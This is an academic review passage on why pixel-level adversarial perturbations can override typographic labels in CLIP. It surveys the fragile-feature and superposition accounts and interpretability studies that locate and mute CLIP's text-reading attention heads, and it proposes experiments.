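The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used deliberately mislabelled pictures. The researchers took each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign it to a target class, and relabelled it as that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When they chose the targets at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have carried patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class.

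In a harder version, the target depended on the original class, so that every dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network could fit these labels perfectly by recognising the visible objects, but it would then get ordinary test images wrong. The trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on a restricted version of ImageNet. This is the closest published parallel to the written-word case, because the visible and invisible evidence consistently point to different classes. But it tests what a new network learns from such images, whereas Fort's attack tests how an already trained network responds to one.

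Not every attack needs fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one model's particular weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues question how useful fragile features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The objection matters for CLIP because it learned by matching pictures to captions, not from a fixed list of labels, and a pattern that helps separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes may be of little use for that task.

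The written word is a robust feature for a person, who can read it equally well before and after the attack. The definitions don't settle whether CLIP's reading of the word is also robust. That depends on how much an invisible perturbation can change the output of CLIP's reading heads, the attention heads that carry information about written text to the class token. If that output can hardly change within the perturbation budget, the attack must succeed by adding other evidence. If it can change, blocking and redirection are both possible, though an attack that aims to raise the score for "dog" won't necessarily use them.

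The relabelling experiment could be repeated with CLIP and stickers. The experimenter would perturb stickered pictures until CLIP assigned them to random target classes, label them with those classes, train a new classifier on them, and test it on photographs without stickers. Success would show that the perturbations contain real, if fragile, features of the target even when a word opposes them. A second test set could contain only written class names on plain backgrounds. If the new classifier assigned a picture of the word DOG to the dog class, without having seen DOG correctly labelled in training, the perturbations would probably share something with writing. That would fit the hypothesis that they redirect CLIP's reading. Failure on this second test would mean little, because a small classifier may not learn to read.

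### Interference between features in superposition

The linear and fragile-feature accounts treat the network mostly as a function from pixels to scores. A third account concerns how it stores information internally. Suppose a layer represents each feature as a direction $v_i$, a vector of length one, and that the activation h is the sum of these directions weighted by how strongly each feature is present:

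$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

A later part of the network can measure feature j by projecting h onto $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The last sum is zero if the directions are at right angles, but a layer with d dimensions has room for only d such directions. A network that stores more than d features must use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each feature then interferes slightly with the measurements of others. This does little harm in ordinary images because few features are active at once.

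An attacker can make the interference add up, as with the pixels. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.05, and a perturbation raises each feature by 0.2. The measured strength of "dog" rises by 1, as if a dog feature had become fully active, although the picture contains no dog. If the signs of the changes were random, they would typically shift it by only 0.1.

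In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features the networks packed into the available dimensions. The researchers then attacked the networks by changing the inputs by up to 10% of the inputs' average length. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain them without it.

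Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments to test whether changing superposition changes robustness, and whether changing robustness changes superposition. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which made them more robust and led them to store fewer features per dimension. In the one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlapping directions seems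 to matter too.

No one can yet set the amount of superposition directly in a full-size image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making a network more robust reduces superposition, not the reverse. They compared versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition by measuring how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct each network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and it should do worse when more features overlap. It did better on the more robust networks, and Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for why other than reduced superposition. But training a network to ignore faint patterns might leave it with fewer features to store, which would make its activations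 easier to reconstruct even if interference had little to do with its robustness.

They also found that the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage of ResNet18 rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the one-step method. The rise under the stronger attack fits the idea that it works by activating many features at once. But the count doesn't show which features caused the misclassification, and a dictionary trained on ordinary images may describe attacked ones poorly.

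### Predicting the attack from the geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, asked whether the arrangement of features predicts the attack itself. They built a synthetic task in which each input contains separate evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input x into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W_e$ and scores class c by projecting the result onto a vector $w_c$. To raise class k relative to class j, for a perturbation of limited total length, the best direction is

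$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

The attack should therefore change the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, including classes unrelated to j or k. In CLIP, the difference between the text embeddings of the target and written classes would replace $w_k - w_j$.

Projected gradient descent found attacks whose cosine similarity with this prediction was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. This match confirms the derivation, but it is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so gradient descent would almost certainly find something close to it.

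Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored them at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. With five dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 92.0% to 33.5% as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to four. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the network had more wrong classes to choose from.

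Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation of why attacks transfer between models. They trained networks from different random starting points and varied how the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When some inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. Correlations that linked all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. If versions of CLIP arrange their features similarly because they learned from the same captions, a perturbation computed on one should often override the written word in another.

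The researchers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and other photograph datasets, with a narrow layer just before the class scores to force the classes to overlap. For each successful attack, they calculated how far the perturbation shifted the scores of the other classes and correlated these shifts with the ones predicted from the class vectors. They left out the original and final classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for attacks of 2/255, with accuracies as percentages.

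| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The correlation falls as the classes get more dimensions, as the theory predicts. But accuracy under attack hardly changes, even with ten dimensions for ten classes, when little interference is left between the class vectors. The vulnerability must then come from something else, perhaps superposition in earlier layers or a different cause altogether. The highest correlation is also partly a result of having only two dimensions, where any movement that raises one class over another has to affect the rest in a partly predictable way. If the classes were spread evenly around a circle, a random movement of this kind would give an average correlation of about 0.6.

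Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Their theory could also be compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' results, since a feature may be fragile because its direction overlaps with others that affect the decision. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that relabelled images can teach a new network because the attacks combine parts of useful computations.

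### The word's share of the margin

Interference could affect the signal from a written word at several points. Near the output, a perturbation could add enough interference in the "dog" direction to outweigh an intact "truck" signal. Earlier, it could change a reading head's attention weights so that the head no longer attends to the sticker. It could also alter the information the head copies, so that the head's output is closer to "dog". The heads may be especially vulnerable because each one works with 64 dimensions in a Base-size encoder, compared with 768 in the residual stream. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.036 in 768, although trained directions aren't random.

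The accounts above explain why some small perturbation can raise the margin, but the margin is a single total. Suppose one could divide it into a part that comes from the reading heads and a part that comes from everything else. In the invented example of the cat with a TRUCK sticker, the margin rises from −7 to +4. Say that the reading heads contribute −9 before the attack and the rest contributes +2, because a cat resembles a dog more than a truck. The same final margin could arise in any of these ways:

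| Explanation | Reading heads after the attack | Everything else after the attack | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading blocked | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Reading redirected | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Reading outweighed | −9 | +13 | +4 |

A perturbation could produce any row of this table, whether it is made of fragile dog features or works through interference. Telling the rows apart requires knowing which of CLIP's attention heads respond to text and measuring what they contribute on the same picture before and after the attack.

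## Finding the parts of CLIP that read text

A small number of attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder are largely responsible for turning a written word into a classification. Researchers found them using pictures with words on them and no pixel attack. This identifies which heads to watch during an attack, but not how they behave in one. The experiments below are published unless described as proposals.

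### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reported that some neurons in CLIP's ResNet encoders respond to a concept whether it is pictured or written. These neurons gave the first clues about which parts of CLIP read text. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first one, a "Spider-Man" neuron, while looking through the images that activated individual neurons. The team named such neurons multimodal, after cells in the human brain that respond to a person or thing in several forms.

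These neurons may explain why typographic attacks work. If the word "pizza" activates the same neuron as a photograph of a pizza, that neuron's output doesn't indicate to later layers which of the two is in the image. Chelsea Voss ran the attack experiments and confirmed the effect in both zero-shot classification and linear probes.

Multimodal neurons respond to both a written word and a picture of what it names, so they are poorly suited to finding where CLIP reads text. Suppose a pixel attack makes CLIP classify a photo of a cat with a word stuck on it as a dog, and a "dog" neuron becomes active. The perturbation may have produced something that resembles the word "dog" or something that resembles a dog, and the neuron's activation would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires looking at earlier layers, where CLIP still processes words and pictures along different paths.

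### Separating words from pictures in the embedding

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) tested how closely CLIP's image encoder ties a word to the thing it names. It replaced the text encoder's labels with pictures of the written class names, so that a photograph of a playground had to match a picture of the word "playground". The encoder chose correctly for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs of places, where chance would be below 0.3%. Ordinary zero-shot classification without tuned captions reached 56.7% and 37.3%. A written word and its object therefore get related embeddings, but these are much less similar than those of a photograph and its caption.

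CLIP can also match pictures of unfamiliar strings to the correct text. The researchers rendered 20,000 random strings of three to eight letters as pictures, and CLIP matched 62% of them to the right string, compared with 76% for real words. Most of these strings were probably not in CLIP's training data, so it must be able to recognise spelling without relying on meaning.

Next they looked for the part of the embedding that holds the spelling. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix W that maps its 512-number embeddings to fewer dimensions. The training data combined photographs, their labels, pictures of words, the words as text, and photographs with words added. One version of W, "learn to spell", brings written words closer to the matching text and pushes photographs away from their labels. Another, "forget to spell", does roughly the opposite. Both include a penalty

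$$\gamma\,\lVert \mathbb{I} - WW^{\top} \rVert$$

which keeps the new dimensions at right angles, so that W mostly selects part of the embedding instead of distorting it. The table gives accuracies in percent. In the last row, CLIP had to pick the word out of about 20,000.

| Task | Original CLIP | Learn to spell, 64 dimensions | Forget to spell, 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
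| Name the object when a word is on the photograph | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Name the word on the photograph | 62.6 | 90.3 | 0.2 |

Before any pixel attack, a linear map to 64 dimensions can identify the word on a photograph nine times out of ten. Removing the word also reduces performance. "Forget to spell" lost 6 points on photographs without words, and Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, measured an average loss of 12 points over ten datasets. Information about words and objects may overlap in the embedding, or the projection may discard too much. Either way, W acts on the finished embedding, so it can't show which parts of the encoder put the word there.

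Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder unchanged. Azuma and Matsui train a single vector that goes into the caption just before the class name, like an extra word. They train it to improve classification of photographs with misleading words, while a second loss term, weighted three times as heavily, keeps the probabilities on ordinary photographs close to those without the prefix. On real photographs with misleading words, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, while average accuracy on ordinary datasets fell by only 0.6 points. The image embeddings didn't change, so they must already have contained enough information about the object to allow this improvement. The result agrees with earlier demonstrations that better captions weaken typographic attacks, but like them, it doesn't show which parts of the image encoder read text.

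### Where the word reaches the class token

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*) traces a written word through the layers of a vision transformer. It studies five encoders from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, ranging from the Base size to "bigG", which has more than a billion parameters.

They took ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture. After every layer, they then trained two linear probes on the class token. One predicted the object and the other the printed word. A probe of this kind computes

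$$\hat y_\ell(x) = w^{\top} h^{\ell}_{\mathrm{cls}}(x) + b$$

where $h^{\ell}_{\mathrm{cls}}(x)$ is the class token's vector at layer ℓ for picture x, and training sets w and b.

Accuracy on the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy on the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all five encoders. Attention generally raised both accuracies, and the MLPs tended to lower them. Only attention can bring information to the class token, so the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible.

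The probe may have reached 99% by learning the words' overall shapes, since it had to tell apart only 100 words in three typefaces. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that CLIP uses it.

### Choosing the heads

To find candidate heads, Hufe and colleagues placed text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs that otherwise contained little writing. They then measured how much of each head's attention went to the text. Let $A^*_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ be the attention that the class token pays to patch t through head i of layer ℓ, leaving out its attention to itself. The Typographic Attention Score is

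$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_t \mathbb{1}(t)\, A^*_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_t A^*_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 for patches in the text region and 0 for the others. Dividing T by the number of photographs gives the average share of attention that goes to the text. The text region lay in the lowest two rows of patches, which make up a seventh of a 14-by-14 grid, so a head that spread its attention evenly would have a share of about one seventh or less.

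In the Base-size encoder, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after these heads. But because the text was always near the bottom of the picture, a head that simply favours that area would also score highly.

The next step partly guards against this because it uses words at random positions. The procedure goes down the ranking and mutes one head at a time, setting only that head's contribution to the class token to zero. The head stays muted if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and otherwise the procedure skips it. The search ends when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point or after ten skips in a row.

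The resulting sets, which the researchers call circuits, contain 8 heads in the Base-size encoder and 24 to 29 in the others. The researchers report that each circuit makes up at most 10.1% of its encoder's heads. That may be an overestimate, because the published totals for the larger encoders correspond to 12 heads per layer, while these encoders have 16. With 16 heads per layer, the highest share is about 7.6%.

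### Turning the word up and down

Muting shows what happens without a head. Hufe and colleagues also varied how strongly the chosen heads drew on the picture. They fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value α between 0 and 1 and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α:

$$A^{\alpha}_{i,\ell} = \left[\,\alpha,\;\; A^*_{i,\ell}\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\lVert A^*_{i,\ell}\rVert}\,\right]$$

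The heads copy only from the patches at α = 0 and copy nothing from them at α = 1. Raising α made the typographic attack steadily weaker, and lowering it made the attack stronger. In the published example, the original model assigns a 96.8% probability to "banana" for a picture of a firearm labelled "banana". Suppressing what the heads copy from the patches makes the model assign 75.4% to "firearm" instead.

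The heads seem to make a similar adjustment without any intervention. In the Base-size encoder, the highest-scoring head (head 5 of layer 6) attends more to the patches when a picture contains writing. Its attention to the patches was enough to separate pictures with added words from the originals fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers looked at originals on which the head was unusually active, they found that many contained watermarks or copyright notices. A pixel attack could therefore block reading by making such a head attend to the class token as if the picture contained no text.

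This is good causal evidence that the chosen heads transmit the information that makes the model predict the written class. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the word, because changing α affects everything a head copies from the patches.

### What muting gains and costs

The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-100, in percent. For comparison, it includes a method that finds the words with text-detection software and blurs them before CLIP receives the picture.

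| Encoder | Misleading word, original | Misleading word, heads muted | Misleading word, blurred | Ordinary pictures, original | Ordinary pictures, heads muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

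Muting raises accuracy by 17 to 22 points on pictures with misleading words and lowers it by at most 0.7 points on ordinary ones. The gain from blurring is a rough estimate of how much the words reduce accuracy in total. Muting recovers 92% of that gain in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-G, which suggests that other parts of ViT-G also transmit the word.

Hufe and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the models pictures of words and a short list of candidates for each. Muting the heads lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0%, but ViT-G's only from 65.1% to 51.4%. The procedure selects heads that CLIP can do without when recognising objects, so it doesn't find every head that helps CLIP read. If a pixel attack left these heads' output unchanged in ViT-G, the perturbation could still have interfered with reading elsewhere in the model.

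### Checking what a head copies

The main objection to Dyslexify in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* is that a head can attend to a patch with writing on it but copy the colour of the paper instead of the text. The study examines what each head outputs as well as where it attends.

The University of Virginia researchers trained a sparse dictionary, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, for each attention head in the last fifth of the layers. In a Base-size encoder, each head's 64-number output gets 1,024 possible features. Each feature belongs to a single head, whereas dictionaries usually cover a whole layer, which lets one feature mix the outputs of several heads. A shared decoder combines all the features to predict what the attention heads together add to the residual stream.

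Two scores are then used to classify the heads. One of them, the Clarity Score, is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a feature most, taken over all pairs. It is high for a feature whose images look alike, such as one for Siamese cats. The images for a writing feature may have only text in common, so its score is low. Heads with unusually low average scores for their layer count as lexical, meaning that they mainly process writing. Computing the score doesn't require class labels or added text.

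The normalised Text Attribution Score measures whether a feature's activation comes from the text. Let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to patch j, $v_j$ the vector the head would copy from there, and $w$ the direction of the feature. The strength of the feature is

$$b = \sum_j a_j\,(v_j\cdot w)$$

and its derivative with respect to $s_j$, the attention score for patch j before the softmax, is

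$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j\cdot w - b)$$

The derivative is positive if patch j supports the feature more than the attention-weighted average does. Heavy attention to a patch isn't enough, because the copied vector must also point in the feature's direction. With $P_{\text{text}}$ for the average positive derivative over the text patches and $P_{\text{rest}}$ for that over the other patches,

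$$\mathrm{nTAS} = \frac{P_{\text{text}}}{P_{\text{text}} + P_{\text{rest}}}$$

A score near 1 means that the text supplies nearly all the support, and 0.5 means no preference. A head's score is the average over its features. To measure each head's effect, the researchers also muted heads one at a time and recorded how much accuracy recovered. The rank correlation between this recovery and the Clarity Score was 0.71 in the Base-size encoder and 0.40 in ViT-H. The attribution score's correlations with recovery were 0.57 in the Base-size encoder and 0.35 in ViT-H. Both scores predict a head's effect, but not well enough to replace measuring it directly.

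The Clarity Score has a weakness because it uses CLIP to measure similarity. CLIP gives similar embeddings to pictures that contain the same word, so a feature that responds to writing can look as coherent as one that responds to cats. When the scoring images contained only five different words, the correlation in ViT-H fell to zero. It recovered when the researchers compared the same images with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without language.

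### Random directions instead of dictionaries

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, describes a method that needs no dictionary. It uses the same attribution score and suppresses heads in the same way, but replaces the trained feature directions with random ones, 16 for each dimension of the head. Scoring uses 1,280 pictures with added text and takes less than a minute for each encoder on one graphics processor.

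They compare the method to a lottery. If a random direction has probability p of isolating the text, the chance that all K directions miss it is $(1-p)^K$, which becomes small for large K. The head's score, however, is an average over all the directions, not the best one. For a random direction u drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d in each of d dimensions, the expected positive derivative for patch j works out as

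$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; a_j\,(v_j - o)\cdot u)\big] = \frac{a_j\,\lVert v_j - o\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

where $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$ is the head's output. The average therefore depends on how much attention a patch receives and how far its vector differs from the head's overall output. (This is approximate for the published score, which takes the ratio for each direction before averaging.) No single direction has to represent text. This would explain why different random seeds give almost the same results. It also means that a high score shows that a head takes something distinctive from the text region, but not that it takes the word.

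The table gives each method's accuracy on three sets of pictures, in percent, averaged over five OpenCLIP encoders. The second set consists of ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image-editing model added realistic text, such as neon signs and billboards.

| Method | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100 with realistic text | ImageNet-100, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
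| Dyslexify, as rerun with the dictionary method | 66.1 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| Dyslexify, as originally reported | 68.5 | – | 81.0 |
| Dictionaries, Clarity Score | 69.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Dictionaries, attribution score | 70.8 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Random directions, attribution score | 71.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

Random directions work as well as trained dictionaries for finding the parts of CLIP that read text. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, a gradient-based ranking that uses no dictionary also predicted the effect of single heads slightly better than the dictionary-based attribution score. The dictionaries add the Clarity Score, which doesn't require pictures with added text, and a list of features that people can inspect.

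On RTA-100, the dictionary method leads Dyslexify's originally reported figures by only one to three points. Its largest published gains are on Disentangling, the set of objects with sticky notes, where the Clarity Score averages 82.4% and Dyslexify 63.7%. That comparison is inexact because the dictionary method's percentages are consistent with a set of 160 pictures, while those for Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix are consistent with 180. With random directions, where all the figures are consistent with 180 pictures, the lead over Dyslexify is 11 points.

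The accuracy loss was larger than average in ViT-bigG. Suppressing the heads selected with the Clarity Score lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.3 points, so some of those heads must do more than process writing. The loss shrank to 0.4 points when the researchers suppressed a head only on pictures where its output was unusually large.

As a control, the researchers suppressed 20 random sets of heads in each encoder, each the same size as the set chosen by the Clarity Score and drawn from the same late layers. Some random sets improved accuracy on pictures with realistic text by as much as 16 points, presumably because they happened to include important reading heads. The Clarity Score's set beat the best random set in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. Random sets also did much more harm on ordinary pictures, lowering accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average. An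 experiment that suppresses heads under pixel attack needs the same control, because a change in the classification may have little to do with reading.

### Where the methods agree

The methods differ in what they require and in what part of CLIP they single out.

| Method | Data and training | What it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of Materzyńska and colleagues | Labelled photographs with added words; trains a matrix | A subspace of the finished embedding |
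| Defense-Prefix | Labelled photographs with added words; trains one vector | Nothing in the image encoder |
| Dyslexify | Text in known positions and labelled pictures; no training | 8 to 29 heads, from any layer |
| Dictionaries, Clarity Score | Unlabelled pictures; trains dictionaries | Heads in the last fifth of the layers |
| Dictionaries, attribution score | As above, plus text in known positions and a small tuning set | Heads in the last fifth of the layers |
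| Random directions | Text in known positions, optionally a small tuning set; no training | Heads in the last fifth of the layers |

Dyslexify and both attribution methods trace much of the typographic effect to a minority of late heads. The Clarity and attribution rankings are also positively correlated in all 29 late layers that the researchers checked across the five encoders. But this agreement comes from one research group testing the same encoders.

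No one has reported how many heads Dyslexify shares with the other methods, but the overlap can't be complete. In the Base-size encoder, Dyslexify's highest-scoring head is in layer 6, outside the last fifth of the encoder, which is two layers with 24 heads in total. Yet both approaches recover a similar amount of accuracy. The earlier head may write information that the later ones pass on, or the heads may partly duplicate each other. Either way, measuring only the last layers could miss where a perturbation first interferes with reading.

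### Attending to text and reading it

To transmit a word, a head has to distinguish "truck" from "ship", not just detect writing, and the attribution score doesn't test for this. Replacing the real words with scrambled, letter-like shapes hardly changed the ranking of heads in the Base-size encoder (a rank correlation of 0.98) and left it similar in ViT-H (0.79). In the Base-size encoder, even blank borders gave a ranking that predicted the heads' effects about as well as real text did, so some of its supposed text heads may just attend to the edges of pictures.

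The dictionaries provide better evidence of reading. From a set of pictures with 100 different words, the researchers found the ten that most activated each feature that responds to text. For 69% of these features in the last layer of the Base-size encoder, at least half of the ten pictures contained the same word. In the late layers of ViT-H, the share ranged from 49% to 78%. Many of the heads must therefore carry information about which word is present. The suppression experiments support this. When Liu and colleagues suppressed the chosen heads in the Base-size encoder, the share of pictures with realistic text for which the model chose the written class fell from 33% to 7%.

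A more direct test has been proposed but not run. It would involve training a probe to identify the written word from each head's contribution to the class token, with different typefaces and positions in training and testing. Scrambled letters would serve as a control. A head would count as reading if it attends to scrambled letters as well as words, but the probe can identify only real words and pronounceable nonsense from its output. It would not count if its output reveals only that text is present.

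### Using the heads in a pixel attack

The selected heads depend on the pictures used to select them, and none of the three head-finding studies tested a pixel attack. Dyslexify adds a head only if muting it along with the heads already muted helps the object outscore the word, so it can skip a head that carries the same word as another. In Fort's experiments, a third class outscores both the object and the word, and a perturbation could produce that result through one of the skipped heads.

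The attention and attribution scores also rely on the experimenter knowing which patches contain writing. A pixel attack changes every patch, so it could make a reading head take "dog" from a patch of plain background. Hufe and colleagues warn that an attacker might craft inputs that make the typographic heads attend more to the picture. They didn't test attacks tailored to their defence, on the grounds that typographic attacks offer no gradient to follow. That reason doesn't apply to pixel attacks, which can follow a gradient.

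The head-finding studies used OpenCLIP encoders, while Fort attacked OpenAI's CLIP. The two share a design but have different weights, so a head number from one can't be used to find the corresponding head in the other.

Before computing any perturbation, it would be sensible to run Dyslexify and the random-direction method on all layers of the exact encoder under attack, and to fix two lists of heads from the results. No one has published this step. The short list would contain the heads that both methods select and that pass the word-naming test, and the longer list would contain every head that either method selects. If the attack leaves the heads on the short list unchanged but changes other heads on the longer list, the perturbation may be interfering with reading through heads that the stricter selection missed.

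## Testing whether the model still reads the word

When a pixel attack makes CLIP classify a cat with a TRUCK sticker as a dog, it is unclear whether information about the word still reaches the class token. Fort ran a few relevant tests in 2021, restricting which pixels the attack could change. A more direct test would be to train simple classifiers to recover the word from CLIP's internal vectors, then apply them to attacked pictures. That test is still a proposal, although a published study has done something similar with pictured objects.

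### Three explanations and their predictions

If reading is blocked, the reading heads may attend less to the sticker, or they may still attend to it but copy information that no longer identifies the word. If reading is redirected, the heads transmit roughly what they would for a sticker that said DOG. If reading is outweighed, the heads still transmit TRUCK, but the perturbation adds stronger evidence for "dog" through other parts of the model.

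| Explanation | Reading heads' attention to the sticker | Word that a probe recovers from the class token | Winning class if this is the only change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading blocked | Falls, or stays the same while the copied vectors change | None, even at the last layer | The depicted class |
| Reading redirected | Stays the same or moves to other patches | The target word, from about the layer where words normally appear | The target class |
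| Reading outweighed | Roughly unchanged | The written word, up to the last layer | The target class |

Attention is the least informative of the three measurements, because unchanged attention is compatible with every row of the table. The winning class is more useful. If the pixel changes only stopped CLIP from reading the word, CLIP should return the depicted class, cat, because the picture is still there. A flip to a target the attacker chose therefore requires added evidence for that target.

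The invented example shows the difference in numbers. The reading heads contributed −9 to the margin of "dog" over "truck", and everything else contributed +2. Silencing the reading heads would put "dog" 2 points ahead of "truck", so the margin would turn positive. But "cat" scored 3 points above "dog" before the attack, and losing the word TRUCK shouldn't change that much. CLIP would choose "cat". To get "dog", the perturbation must also add more than 3 points of evidence for dogs over cats. An experimenter should therefore record a second margin,

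$$m_{\text{depicted}} = 100\; I \cdot (T_{\text{target}} - T_{\text{depicted}})$$

which blocking by itself should leave roughly where it was.

A single flip may still be a coincidence. If the target was already close behind the depicted class, a small disturbance could put it first. The sticker also hides part of the object, so the baseline should be the class CLIP chooses when the sticker is blank. Attacking the same picture towards several targets removes most of the doubt. Besides the depicted and written classes, CIFAR-10 has eight others to target. If the attack only blocked the word, the same class would win all eight times, so an attack that reaches all eight targets must add something specific to each. Fort writes that he could change the decision to any class he wanted, though he shows only a few examples.

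This rules out blocking as the whole explanation but not as part of it. A perturbation could weaken the word and add evidence for the target at the same time. The attack's objective makes this mixture likely, because lowering the "truck" score by one point improves the margin as much as raising the "dog" score by one point. But once "truck" has fallen below "cat", weakening the word further no longer helps "dog" win, so the perturbation might only partly damage reading and get the rest of its effect in other ways.

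### Fort's tests inside and outside the sticker

On 15 March 2021, after discussing his results with Shah and Yihui Quek, Fort added several tests to his blog post. One used the picture of the bird with the DEER sticker, which the model had classified as an automobile at 98% after an attack on every pixel. When Fort left the sticker's pixels unchanged and altered only the rest of the picture, "automobile" still reached 96%.

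Changing only the sticker's pixels, with the same budget, worked less well and in many cases didn't change the winning class. In one case that Fort calls typical, the probability of the target class, "ship", rose, but not enough to win. The probability of "bird", which the picture showed, rose too. Fort interprets this as a sign that the attack had partly damaged the model's ability to read the sticker.

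The probability of the depicted class rose, as expected under partial blocking. If the perturbation had only added evidence for "ship", the probabilities of "bird" and the written class would have fallen in proportion. "Bird" could rise only if the written class fell relative to it. This is the best sign in Fort's post that pixel changes can weaken a word, but the attack could change only the sticker, and an attack on the whole picture may not need to weaken the word.

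The attack outside the sticker shows that an attacker can override the word without altering its letters. That fits outweighing well, but it doesn't prove that CLIP still read the word. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a perturbation can reduce the sticker's share by raising the attention scores of other patches. Suppose a picture has 49 patches, 5 of them covered by the sticker, and a head's attention scores before the softmax are 4 for the sticker patches and 0 for the others. The sticker then gets 86% of the head's attention to the patches. If the perturbation raises the other 44 scores to 2, the sticker's share drops to 46%, even though its pixels haven't changed. Heads in earlier layers also copy information between patches, so changes elsewhere in the picture can alter the vectors at the sticker's positions.

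The 96% and 98% figures mainly show that the attack succeeded. The gap between them is weak evidence of how much the sticker's pixels matter, because it corresponds to a score difference of about 0.7, and attacks like Fort's slow down once the target has most of the probability.

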